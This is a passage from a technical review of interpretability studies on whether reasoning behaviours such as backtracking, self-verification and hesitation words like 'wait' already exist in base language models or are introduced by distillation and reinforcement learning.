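Both crosscoder studies penalised decoder length, and neither reports latent scaling. Troitskii and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder's team and ask readers to take their classification "with a grain of salt". The same caution applies to the self-reflection and verification features that Baek and Tegmark found. Baek and Tegmark could not steer the base model with these features, which supports their reading, but the base model could still contain weak versions that have little effect.

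Galichin and colleagues avoid the problem with decoder lengths, but a feature that training has rotated can still fall below their similarity threshold of 0.7. Ward's base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors have nearly the same effect on the distilled model, but their similarity is 0.74, so they would barely count as the same feature.

In the last row of Galichin's results, the method missed 40 to 49% of the features even with the right model and the right kind of text. So if the base model had all 46 features in unchanged form, we would expect the test to find roughly half of them there, but it found about two. Missed matches alone cannot explain a shortfall that large. Most of these features are either missing from the base model or point in a noticeably different direction there, and the test cannot distinguish these two cases.

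The findings on backtracking conflict less than they appear to. Ward's direction comes from an early layer and from the sentence before the backtrack, and it doesn't directly make the word "wait" more likely. Galichin's features come from a much later layer, and the team selected them because they were active near such words. A base model could have the early signal but lack the later features that respond to it. Training would then have produced most of the circuit that connects them.

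The early signal is well supported for the Llama pair, because both models read the same text and the base-derived vector had a causal effect. The absence of the later features is less certain and may not extend to models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Verification

Some evidence about verification comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1's recipe to train a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained model wrote in a very regular format, which made it easier to study how it checked its answers. The team found weights in its MLP layers that encode words such as "success" and "incorrect". They could disable the checking by switching off as few as three attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

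Lee and colleagues report similar components in their base model and in a general reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. This supports the idea that training draws on components the base model already had. But CountDown is an unusually easy case. Unlike an ordinary mathematics problem, it gives the target answer in the prompt, so checking an answer only requires comparing two numbers, a skill that is useful to a base model for many other tasks.

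To study that harder case, researchers train probes to predict whether a model's answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) did this for five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. They split each solution at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another language model judge the intermediate answer in each piece. Then they trained a probe on the activation at the end of each piece and measured its AUC. This is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.84 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH benchmark and above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME.

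A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthened the signal. But the distilled model's probe used activations from that model's own long solutions, while the other probe used activations from the instruction-tuned model's own short ones. A long solution may contain several checks, and a probe could learn from their results, so the difference in text alone might explain much of the gap. Ward's design would separate the two explanations by running the base model on the distilled model's solutions and training the probe on the base model's activations.

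In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) did compare the base model directly, but they looked for a simpler kind of information. They had Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version and its distilled version write solutions in numbered steps. Then they trained linear probes to predict which step came next from the activation just before it.

The probes worked well in the base model, and probes trained on one of the three models mostly reached more than 90% accuracy on the others. The base model therefore represents how far a solution has progressed, in a form that training largely preserves. Distillation mainly changed how early in the network a probe could detect that the final answer was near. At the first layer, accuracy was above 99% in the distilled model and 93% in the base model.

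Sun, Dong and colleagues also found a signal of whether a solution is correct, as distinct from nearly finished. Probes for correctness reached an AUC of up to 0.87 near the end of a solution, compared with about 0.63 from the opening steps. They report this for the instruction-tuned model, so it does not establish what the base model represents. The same limitation applies to the arithmetic studies described earlier, in which instruction-tuned models held information about the correct sum but in one case failed to use it.

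*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares a model's activations with its output probabilities as ways to pick the valid answer from several candidates, without changing the model's weights. Choosing the answer the model rated most probable scored 55.1 on average over eight reasoning tests. A linear probe on the activations scored 59.5, and the complete detector, which also uses the activations, scored 73.1. The activations therefore separate valid from invalid reasoning better than the output probabilities do. The paper calls the network a "base model", but the term may only mean the unmodified network underneath the detector, and that network could already have been instruction-tuned.

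These results make it likely that base models carry some information about whether reasoning is correct, and Lee's experiment shows that parts of a checking mechanism can exist before reinforcement learning. This evidence is broader than the evidence for backtracking, since it comes from several tasks and kinds of training. But it is less direct, because none of these experiments demonstrates a causal effect in a plain base model doing ordinary mathematics.

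Reasoning training does not teach a model to use this information fully either. When Zhang and colleagues stopped a reasoning model as soon as their probe was confident that an intermediate answer was correct, it wrote up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Otherwise, the model kept checking even though its activations already contained enough information to judge the answer.

### Uncertainty

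The evidence is weakest for uncertainty, partly because researchers use the word for two things. A model can use doubtful words such as "perhaps", or its activations can contain an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Either could occur without the other.

The dictionary studies mostly concern writing that expresses doubt. Galichin and colleagues found their features by looking near words of hesitation and reflection, and they classify feature 61104, which produced the large gain on AIME, as an uncertainty feature. Its effect on accuracy suggests that it affects more than word choice. But they report the base model's results as a single percentage for all 46 features, so we can't tell whether uncertainty features are more or less likely than the others to appear in the base model.

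The boundary between uncertainty and backtracking is also unclear. Ward and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o's labels differed from their word count, and found sentences they considered backtracking that GPT-4o had labelled as uncertainty. A sentence like "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" expresses doubt and may also begin a change of course. If human readers and language models label such sentences differently, a feature called "uncertainty" in one study may correspond to "backtracking" in another.

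The probes of Zhang and colleagues come closer to an internal estimate of error. Their scores were well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on, so answers given an 80% probability of being correct were right about 80% of the time. The average discrepancy was mostly 10 percentage points or less. Calibration got worse on harder problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH had a discrepancy of 3 points on MATH and 28 points on AIME. The estimate therefore depends partly on the problems used to train the probe, and it comes from reasoning models.

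The obvious substitute for such an estimate in a base model is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* found that this probability was the weakest guide to validity and that most of the useful information was in the activations. If the same is true of plain base models, researchers would have to look for uncertainty in their activations too, while the models read reasoning that is sometimes wrong. The evidence so far gives little reason to believe either that training creates the representation of uncertainty or that the base model already had it.

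## What makes a distilled reasoning model write "wait"

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with other language models across seven model families and reports that the reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for the others. Such a correction often opens with "wait", but the word may not mean that the model has detected a mistake. Ward's backtracking direction suggests that a base model already has a signal that can trigger this behaviour, but it doesn't show how the trained model uses that signal.

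Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, traced the word through a model's computation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its distilled version, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. (This is Nathan Hu; a different Hu led the work on Open-Reasoner-Zero.)

### A sparse model of the change

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders describe activations. A transcoder describes a computation: it reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, using a few active features at a time. A transcoder for a whole MLP layer usually needs 20 to 200 active features per token. Hu and colleagues found that the change in an MLP layer during fine-tuning is much easier to model than the layer itself. They therefore keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder to supply only the correction, which they call a transcoder adapter. For an input $x$ at layer $\ell$:

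$$T^{\ell}(x) = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\right) + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{MLP}^{\ell}_{\text{base}}(x) + T^{\ell}(x) \approx \text{MLP}^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

The adapters run inside a copy of the distilled model that uses the base model's MLP layers but keeps its own attention layers and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). Training changes only the adapters' parameters.

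Four equally weighted terms in the training loss measure accuracy. One compares the copy's next-token probabilities with the distilled model's, and another compares the two residual streams after every layer. The other two, the bridging losses, feed one model's activations at a given layer into the other model's remaining layers and compare the resulting prediction with the distilled model's. They discourage solutions in which later adapters correct the errors of earlier ones, so that the output is right but the intermediate steps are wrong. A fifth term penalises active features, as in a sparse autoencoder.

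Each of the 28 layers has 8,192 features, about 229,000 in all. The training data were 50,000 solutions written by QwQ-32B, mostly to mathematics problems, totaling about 380 million tokens. Hu and colleagues trained five adapters of different sparsity, with an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on each token.

This design avoids the false "new" features that crosscoders can produce, because every adapter feature represents a difference between the two models' MLP computations. But the pattern that activates the feature may already exist in the base model, as the repurposing view predicts.

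### How closely the adapters match the distilled model

Hu and colleagues took 5 million tokens generated by the distilled model and counted how often another model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's. The base model's differed on 39.2% of tokens. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%. When they fine-tuned all the MLP weights instead, the rate was still 8.5%. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the training data, since R1-Distill was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the adapters on QwQ-32B's.

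On four benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gap between the base and distilled models. Their responses were about as long as the distilled model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to 13,000 on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition.

The sparsest adapter has fewer than three active features per token across the entire network, but this count excludes the constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ that each layer adds to every token. Hu and colleagues cite work by Sinii and others in which training only such vectors was enough to bring out reasoning. Part of the match may therefore come from these vectors rather than from the features.

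The adapters model only MLP layers, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether the distilled model's attention and embeddings produce the reasoning by themselves. They put the base model's MLP layers into the distilled model and added no adapters. This base-MLP hybrid disagreed with the distilled model on 28.5% of tokens. It scored 5.0% on AIME25 and 56.0% on MATH-500, and its responses averaged about 1,200 tokens. Adding worked examples to the prompt made it worse, and refitting the parameters that rescale activations between layers hardly helped.

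The changes to attention and embeddings are thus not enough to produce long reasoning. They could still be important, because some of the hybrid's poor performance may come from combining parts that were never trained together. About 32% of its responses broke down into repetitive text, compared with 0.2% of the distilled model's. Testing the opposite hybrid, with the base model's attention and the distilled model's MLP layers, would help measure how much the attention changes contribute.

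### What the adapter features respond to

To survey what distillation changed, Hu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify 7,000 features, 250 from each layer, of an adapter with an average of 1.4 active features per layer. For each feature, GPT-5-mini was given up to ten passages in which the feature was most active and the tokens whose scores the feature raises. It classified about 48% of the features as general language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% as technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% related to behaviour typical of reasoning models.

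Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may work more by increasing domain knowledge than by adding mechanisms specific to reasoning. The judge's instructions make this hard to establish. They define the reasoning category by the "think out loud" style of reasoning models, which includes doubts, self-corrections and announced checks. "Therefore" counts as language, and "let x be" counts as mathematics. A feature that helped the model choose a good substitution would probably be classed as mathematics, although choosing a substitution is reasoning in the ordinary sense. The 8.6% is therefore the share of features related to a style of writing.

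A feature that is active on chemical formulas doesn't necessarily represent knowledge of chemistry. It might change how carefully the model treats a formula it already understood. The census also counts every feature once, regardless of how often it is active or whether it affects the answer.

The labels are imperfect. In a separate test, a language model described each feature from its strongest examples, and a model then used the description to identify passages that activate the feature. It was right 82–84% of the time on passages with the strongest activation but only 69–73% on ordinary activating passages, where guessing would give 50%. A label may therefore describe a feature's strongest activations better than its usual ones.

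Labels for reasoning features need particular care because a feature may respond to "wait" or "but" and have no connection to the reasoning around the word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested autoencoder features that were more active on step-by-step solutions than on direct answers. Inserting a few words associated with these features into text without any reasoning activated many of them.

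Language models can also misjudge whole sentences. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) asked experts and two language models to decide which of 60 sentences, written by a model before and after reinforcement learning, revised an earlier step. The weighted estimate of the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% using the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% using one language model's labels.

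### Tracing one "wait"

The census doesn't show what the features do together, so Hu and colleagues also examined individual predictions. They used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each part of a computation contributed to an output. The method starts from the score for the predicted token and passes credit backwards through the network. The nodes of their graph are the input tokens, the adapter features and the final token scores. Credit also passes through the base model's MLP layers, but these are not nodes.

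The problem comes from AIME25 and asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$, these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since

$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56,$$

The value $b + 7$ must divide 56. Since $b$ is greater than 9, $b + 7$ can only be 28 or 56, so the bases are 21 and 49 and their sum is 70. The model with the adapter wrote that the sum is 70 after about 1,100 tokens, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

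The largest contributions came from what Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features, which are adapter features that directly raise the scores of words like "wait". The few other adapter features that influenced these were template features, which are active only on the formatting of the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. This formatting is the same for every problem, so template features cannot carry information about the particular problem being solved. They may signal to the later layers that the text is a reasoning model's response, in which hesitation is common.

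The rest of the credit flowed from the input tokens to the output features without passing through other adapter features. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the output features mostly read representations the base model already had, in line with Ward's finding. Earlier hesitation words in the solution also contributed to the score for "Wait". Language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, so one "wait" may make another more likely.

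Neither the token "70" nor adapter features for verification or doubt received meaningful credit. One would expect at least one of them to receive some if the model had been checking its answer. Hu and colleagues found similar graphs when the model wrote "wait" in the middle of a solution, and when a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused it.

### Removing and adding the hesitation features

A graph explains one prediction, and only approximately. To test the graph's explanation over whole solutions, Hu and colleagues selected two groups of features. The first group was 4,812 hesitation output features, which had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most. The second was 811 template features, which had at least 80% of their strongest examples at the same position in the prompt's formatting. Together the groups make up about 2.4% of the adapter. The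 researchers removed these groups from the adapter, and in a second experiment added them to the base-MLP hybrid without the rest of the adapter.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Base-MLP hybrid | Near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
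| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is no surprise that "wait" becomes rarer when features chosen for promoting it are removed. Adding features is more informative. Adding both groups together produced far more hesitation than the sum of their separate effects, which supports the connection between them in the graph. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

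Without the two groups, the average response shrank from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, on AMC23 (an easier mathematics competition) and on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). On AIME25 it fell from 26% to 20%. That is about 18 fewer correct answers out of 300 (30 problems with ten attempts at each), so chance may explain part of the drop. But AIME25 is the hardest of the three mathematics benchmarks, so rechecking the work is most likely to help there.

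Hu and colleagues also suppressed the same features in the distilled model itself by running a negative copy of them beside its MLP layers. The output became incoherent when the copy ran at full strength. At half strength, responses again became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly more than in the adapter experiment.

### Habit or detected error

These results suggest that much of the distilled model's hesitation is habit, and that it often writes "wait" where such text usually contains it, whether or not something is wrong. Troitskii and colleagues took a similar view of the features that most strongly promote "wait" in the distilled Llama model. Their best guess was that these features simply make the word more likely, and they could not tell whether the features also trigger any particular kind of reasoning.

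The role of a "wait" also depends on where it comes in the solution. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes hesitations before and after the point where the model's probability for the answer jumps. The early ones tend to extend or revise the reasoning, while the late ones mostly double-check or summarise a result the model has already reached. The "wait" after 70 looks like a late one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines a small Qwen model's solution that contains both kinds. Two early hesitations improved the model's reading of the problem. A later one reopened an answer the model had already derived and checked, adding about 700 tokens without any benefit.

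A model can reason well without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" no longer appeared in a sample of 3 million tokens. The word also disappeared when the researchers raised the token limit, which suggests that the training wasn't just favouring shorter responses because long ones often hit the limit and earned no reward.

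However, a word can be habitual and still carry information about errors. Kou and colleagues found that errors made "wait" more likely in OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose base already wrote the word before reinforcement learning. They prepared pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and let the model continue each for two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the errors and 25.4% of the correct versions, compared with 47.1% and 19.9% for the base model.

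Most of its hesitations could still follow correct work, because correct steps are more common than errors. Suppose that one step in 20 is wrong and that the rates from the experiment apply. The share of hesitations that follow an error is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.737}{0.05 \times 0.737 + 0.95 \times 0.254} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. A researcher who picked one "wait" at random would probably find no error before it, even though an error makes the word almost three times as likely.

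The graph for the answer 70 is weak evidence that the distilled model cannot detect errors, because the answer was right and an error detector should have been inactive. The graphs from the middle of solutions and from the prompt with the typo are better evidence, but there are only a few of them. A stronger test would run R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on pairs of solutions like those of Kou and colleagues, and compare the graphs for a "wait" after an error with those for a "wait" after correct work.

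A check in the attention layers would also be hard to see, because the adapters leave the distilled model's attention as it is and don't divide it into features. Such a check is plausible, since the checking in Lee's CountDown model depended on a few attention heads. Attribution methods also commonly treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they can miss a mechanism that works by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to.

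The base model's own computation is hidden in a similar way. If its MLP layers detect a likely error in a step, and a hesitation output feature responds to that signal, the graph shows only a link from the input tokens to the output feature. Hu and colleagues would find no verification feature, because distillation did not have to create one. The model would still be responding to errors, through an existing signal that distillation connected to the word "wait". The missing credit for "70" is evidence against a check of that particular answer, but not against this mechanism in general.

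Some of the adapter's features do seem to respond to the content of the reasoning. Hu and colleagues give examples, including one feature that is active where a result contradicts the problem statement and another that is active where the model asks whether it has found all the solutions. These features played no visible part in the "wait" after 70, but they may matter for other hesitations or for what the model does afterward.

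R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's use of "wait" may be so weakly related to errors because of how the model learned the word. According to Kou and colleagues, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces began using "wait" although their base models hardly used it, whereas 17 of 18 models trained only by reinforcement learning from such bases did not. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes it between 3 and 6 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. It was trained to predict where DeepSeek-R1 would write the word. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote it after finding an error that the smaller model could not detect, the smaller model could still lower its loss by learning which phrases usually precede the word and where it usually appears.

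## Whether a base model can reason when told which step to take next

Making a base model write "wait" would prove little, because a distilled model can learn where the word usually appears without learning to find errors. Venhoff and colleagues run a stricter test with their hybrid, in which the reasoning model steers the base model. They measure whether the base model solves more problems this way than it does alone.

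The final version of this work, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, concludes that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, adds new kinds of step. The first version, from October 2025, had suggested that distillation too might mainly teach timing.

### Sorting sentences into kinds of step

The method needs a list of steps. The researchers didn't want the list to come from their own ideas about reasoning, so they took it from their small sentence-level autoencoder, which has 5 to 15 features in the final version. The autoencoder keeps the three most active features for each sentence and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising active features.

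The first version used 430,122 sentences from answers to 12,102 questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark that includes law, economics and engineering. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a title and description for each feature from example sentences. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then graded each candidate list on whether the descriptions were good enough to sort sentences by, how well sentences fitted their categories, and whether the categories were distinct. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked these grades against human judgement.

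The researchers had also tried to use the angles between the autoencoder's decoder vectors to measure how distinct the categories were. The cosine similarities were close to 1 for every dictionary, so the measure was no help in telling a good list of categories from a bad one. The categories are therefore easier to tell apart by their descriptions than by their directions in the network. This matters less for the steering, which uses vectors that the researchers trained separately.

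### One vector for each kind of step

For each category $c$, the researchers search for a vector that makes the base model likely to write what the reasoning model wrote:

$$v_c = \arg\min_{v}\; -\sum_{(p,s)} \sum_t \log P_{\text{base}}\left(s_t \mid p,\, s_{<t};\, v\right)$$

Here $s$ is a sentence of category $c$ from one of the reasoning model's solutions, $p$ is everything before $s$, and $v$ is the vector added to the base model's activations at one layer.

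In the first version, that layer was a little over a third of the way through the network, or layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For each category, the team took the 8,192 sentences that activated the feature most and kept the 2,048 to which the base model assigned the lowest probability. These sentences can provide the most training signal for a vector, but they are also the least like what the base model would write.

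The first version also used a general vector, which the paper calls a bias vector. The team trained it on randomly chosen passages from the reasoning model's solutions so that it would capture what they all share, such as writing in the first person. They then kept it fixed while training the category vectors.

### How the hybrid writes a solution

The hybrid works one token at a time. Both models receive the problem and everything the base model has written so far. If they predict the same next token, the base model writes it without steering. If they disagree, the autoencoder takes the reasoning model's activations and picks the most active category. A small network sets the strength of that category's steering vector, and the base model predicts again with the vector added.

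Suppose the base model has written down the formula for a distance and is about to guess the answer, while the reasoning model would start substituting numbers. The reasoning model's activations would then favour a calculation category, and the vector would push the base model to calculate. Because the same vector is used for every problem, it can't specify which numbers to substitute, so the base model has to find them itself.

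In Venhoff and colleagues' terms, the vectors stand for the mechanisms, and the reasoning model supplies the heuristics by choosing between them.

### Results on nine pairs

Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B is a typical case among the larger RL-trained models. On MATH-500, the base model scored 63.9%, the hybrid 75.7% and the trained model 87.6%. The share of the gap that the hybrid recovered is

$$\frac{75.7 - 63.9}{87.6 - 63.9} = \frac{11.8}{23.7} \approx 0.50$$

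or about half. If the hybrid had solved five more of the 500 problems, the recovery would have been about four percentage points higher.

The four Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs recovered about 76% of the gap on average, but the results varied widely. On the paper's two MATH test sets, the pairs with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters recovered about 83 to 107%, while those with 7 and 32 billion recovered 49 to 60%. (A figure above 100% means the hybrid did better than the reasoning model.) Four pairs are too few to establish a trend with size, but in the two larger ones, choosing the right step left roughly 40 to 50% of the improvement unexplained, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a bigger model.

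Venhoff and colleagues give 11% as the share of the SFT gap recovered, but that figure is an average over five pairs, including the mixed case, QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%, which implies that QwQ-32B recovered roughly 20%, far less than the models trained only with reinforcement learning.

The limit on answer length may have inflated all of these percentages. The models had at most 2,048 tokens per answer, while the distilled model that Hu, Ward and colleagues studied averaged around 4,000 on MATH-500. If the limit cut off the reasoning model's longer solutions, it lowered that model's score, which shrank the gap and made the hybrid's share of it look larger. For example, in the first version Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.1% on MATH-500, its hybrid 74.6% and the distilled model 85.7%, so the hybrid recovered 58% of the gap. If the distilled model could score 94% with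 a higher limit, the same hybrid score would amount to a recovery of only 44%.

So a short limit could explain the low recovery for the distilled models only if it hurt their hybrids even more. That is possible, since a hybrid that takes on the distilled model's wordy style may also run out of tokens. The results cover only what training adds within the first 2,048 tokens, and much of the rechecking in a long solution comes later.

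### Which steps the hybrids could choose from

The categories in the final version differ between the two kinds of training. The table lists the categories named for doubt or checking in eight of the nine reasoning models.

| Reasoning model | Training | Number of categories | Categories for doubt or checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | None |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | None |
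| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 15 | None |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 15 | Reevaluation Signals, Validating Reasoning Steps, Acknowledging Uncertainty |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 15 | Self-Checking, Result Confirmation, Expressing Uncertainty |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 5 | Metacognitive Markers |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 15 | Verifying Intermediate Results, Expressing Uncertainty |
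| QwQ-32B | Both | 10 | Meta-Cognitive Check-ins |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, the remaining model, has none either. The categories of the RL-trained models have titles like "Stepwise Analysis", "Recalling Standard Equations" and "Conclusion Statements". Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B has two categories for calculation, one mostly for announcing it ("Now, perform the multiplication:") and one for doing the arithmetic. The closest category to a check is "Evaluating Options" in the 32-billion-parameter model, where the model compares candidate answers and describes some as unlikely.

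The RL-trained models may still check their work, because with only 10 categories for all their sentences, a rare behaviour would be grouped into a larger category. But no vector was dedicated to backtracking or verifying, which limits what we can conclude from the 76%. The RL hybrids mostly prompt the base model to plan, recall, calculate and conclude, which any model trained on textbooks should be able to do. Their success is therefore good evidence that the order of ordinary steps matters a great deal, but it is little evidence that the base model can backtrack or verify when told to.

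Some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. A base model can reach the right result but fail to state it in the form the grader expects. One category of Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B's sentences, "Answer Declaration", covers those that announce the final answer, often in a box. Steering the base model toward this category at the right moment could get a correct result marked as correct. Du and colleagues found that steering a small Qwen model improved its formatting much more than its correctness, so this is a real possibility for the two small pairs. Grading the base model's solutions by content, regardless of format, would show whether formatting explains some of the gain.

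### How the claim changed

The first version covered only five pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models were distilled, and only QwQ-32B was itself trained with reinforcement learning. These were the results on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 10.7% |
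| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% | 8.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the hybrids steered between 6.5% and 21.5% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues reported the 91% in their abstract and concluded that base models already have the mechanisms for reasoning. They thought distillation might also mainly teach smaller models when to use each strategy.

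Some of these percentages are weakly supported. The last two rows have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but list its score as 59.4% in one and 63.4% in the other. With the higher score, the recovery for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B falls from 57% to about 50%. That model's 82% recovery on GSM8K was a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did worse on GSM8K than its base, 80.8% against 83.8%. The hybrid also scored 80.8%, so the formula would give a recovery of 100% even though the hybrid did worse than the base, and the paper sensibly reports zero instead.

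The distilled pairs averaged about 42% over both benchmarks in the first version and about 8.5% in the final one. QwQ-32B fell from 91% on MATH-500 and 58% on GSM8K to roughly 20%. The final version includes other models and some new dictionaries, but the change in how the hybrid sets the strength of the push may matter most.

In the first version, the hybrid applied each steering vector to the base model at several strengths, which could give several different next tokens, and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. For the smaller models, there were ten strengths and five choices of how far back in the text to apply the vector, so the reasoning model could be choosing among as many as 50 candidates. The reasoning model was therefore helping to pick the words as well as naming the type of step.

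When the researchers allowed only six strengths, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's recovery was 0% on GSM8K and 39% on MATH-500. With all 50 settings, it rose to 65% and 58%. The vectors may have needed careful tuning, or the hybrid may have improved because the reasoning model had more tokens to choose from. The final version's small network gives the reasoning model less influence over the wording, which makes the results easier to interpret. Recovery for the distilled models is much lower in that version, which suggests that the older procedure had helped them substantially.

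In another abstract of the paper, apparently from between the two versions, Venhoff and colleagues already contrast RL with distillation. They count five RL-trained models, evidently including QwQ-32B, and say that distillation "affects the mechanisms themselves". In the final abstract, they say that distillation installs new mechanisms, and in the lay summary they refer to "genuinely new skills".

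Moving QwQ-32B out of the RL-trained group was reasonable given its training, but it also widened the gap between the groups. If the RL-trained group had kept QwQ-32B, with its recovery of about 20%, the group's average would have been around 65%.

### What the ablations say about timing

An ablation removes or scrambles one part of a system to see what that part contributed. The first version reports three ablations on QwQ-32B and MATH-500, all with the general vector in place.

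| What steers the base model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0% |
| The general vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| The general vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| The general vector and category vectors, with the category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| The full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

Venhoff and colleagues take this as support for their view, since the hybrid did best when it was given the right vector at the right moment. It beat the version with random categories by 6.6 points, or 33 problems out of 500, and chance would not easily produce a gap that large.

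However, most of the improvement came from the general vector, which is the same whatever step comes next. It accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points that the hybrid gained, so pushing the base model to write more like QwQ-32B in general helped about twice as much as telling it which kind of step to take. One could still say that the base model had the ability and needed only a push to show it, but telling it when to take each kind of step was the smaller part of that push.

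Adding category vectors at random moments helped no more than adding random directions. The benefit of a category vector therefore depends on when it is added. The comparison with random directions is less informative, because the random vectors all had length 1 and the trained category vectors may have been much longer.

All three ablations concern the pair that the final version treats as mixed, so they don't show how much of the 76% for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models came from choosing the right steps.

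### How much the reasoning model can pass on through its choices

The vectors themselves are too few to store the answers, but a sequence of choices between them can carry much more, just as 26 letters can spell out any answer. If the reasoning model steers 30 tokens and chooses among 15 categories each time, its choices could carry up to

$$30 \times \log_2 15 \approx 117 \text{ bits}$$

while a whole number between 0 and 999 takes about 10. Thirty is a realistic number. The first version's QwQ-32B hybrid steered about 31 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 98 on MATH-500.

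This is only an upper limit. Nobody trained the base model to decode such a message, and most of the choices are probably predictable from the text. For example, a calculation is the expected next step after "substitute these values into the equation". So this limit gives no reason to think that the reasoning model conveys answers through its choices. It only means that the small number of vectors doesn't rule out help with the solution.

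The reasoning model can also help in simpler ways. The hybrid steers only where the two models' predictions differ, so when it doesn't steer, the base model's prediction already matches the reasoning model's. Suppose the base model is about to write "5 + 8 = 16", while the reasoning model would write 13. This difference triggers steering at exactly that token. The steering vector contains no information about 13, but it may disturb the base model's prediction enough for its second choice to win, and the second choice may well be right.

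Or the reasoning model may notice that a finished solution is wrong and call for another look. Very little information is needed for this to matter. Take the base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which gets 63.9% of MATH-500 right. If a perfect judge told it only "try again" after each wrong answer, and a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, its accuracy would be

$$0.639 + 0.361 \times 0.639 \approx 0.87$$

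which is about what the trained model scores. Real second attempts would do worse, because a problem that defeats a model once is usually one of the harder ones. Still, one well-placed signal per problem could in principle close a large part of the gap.

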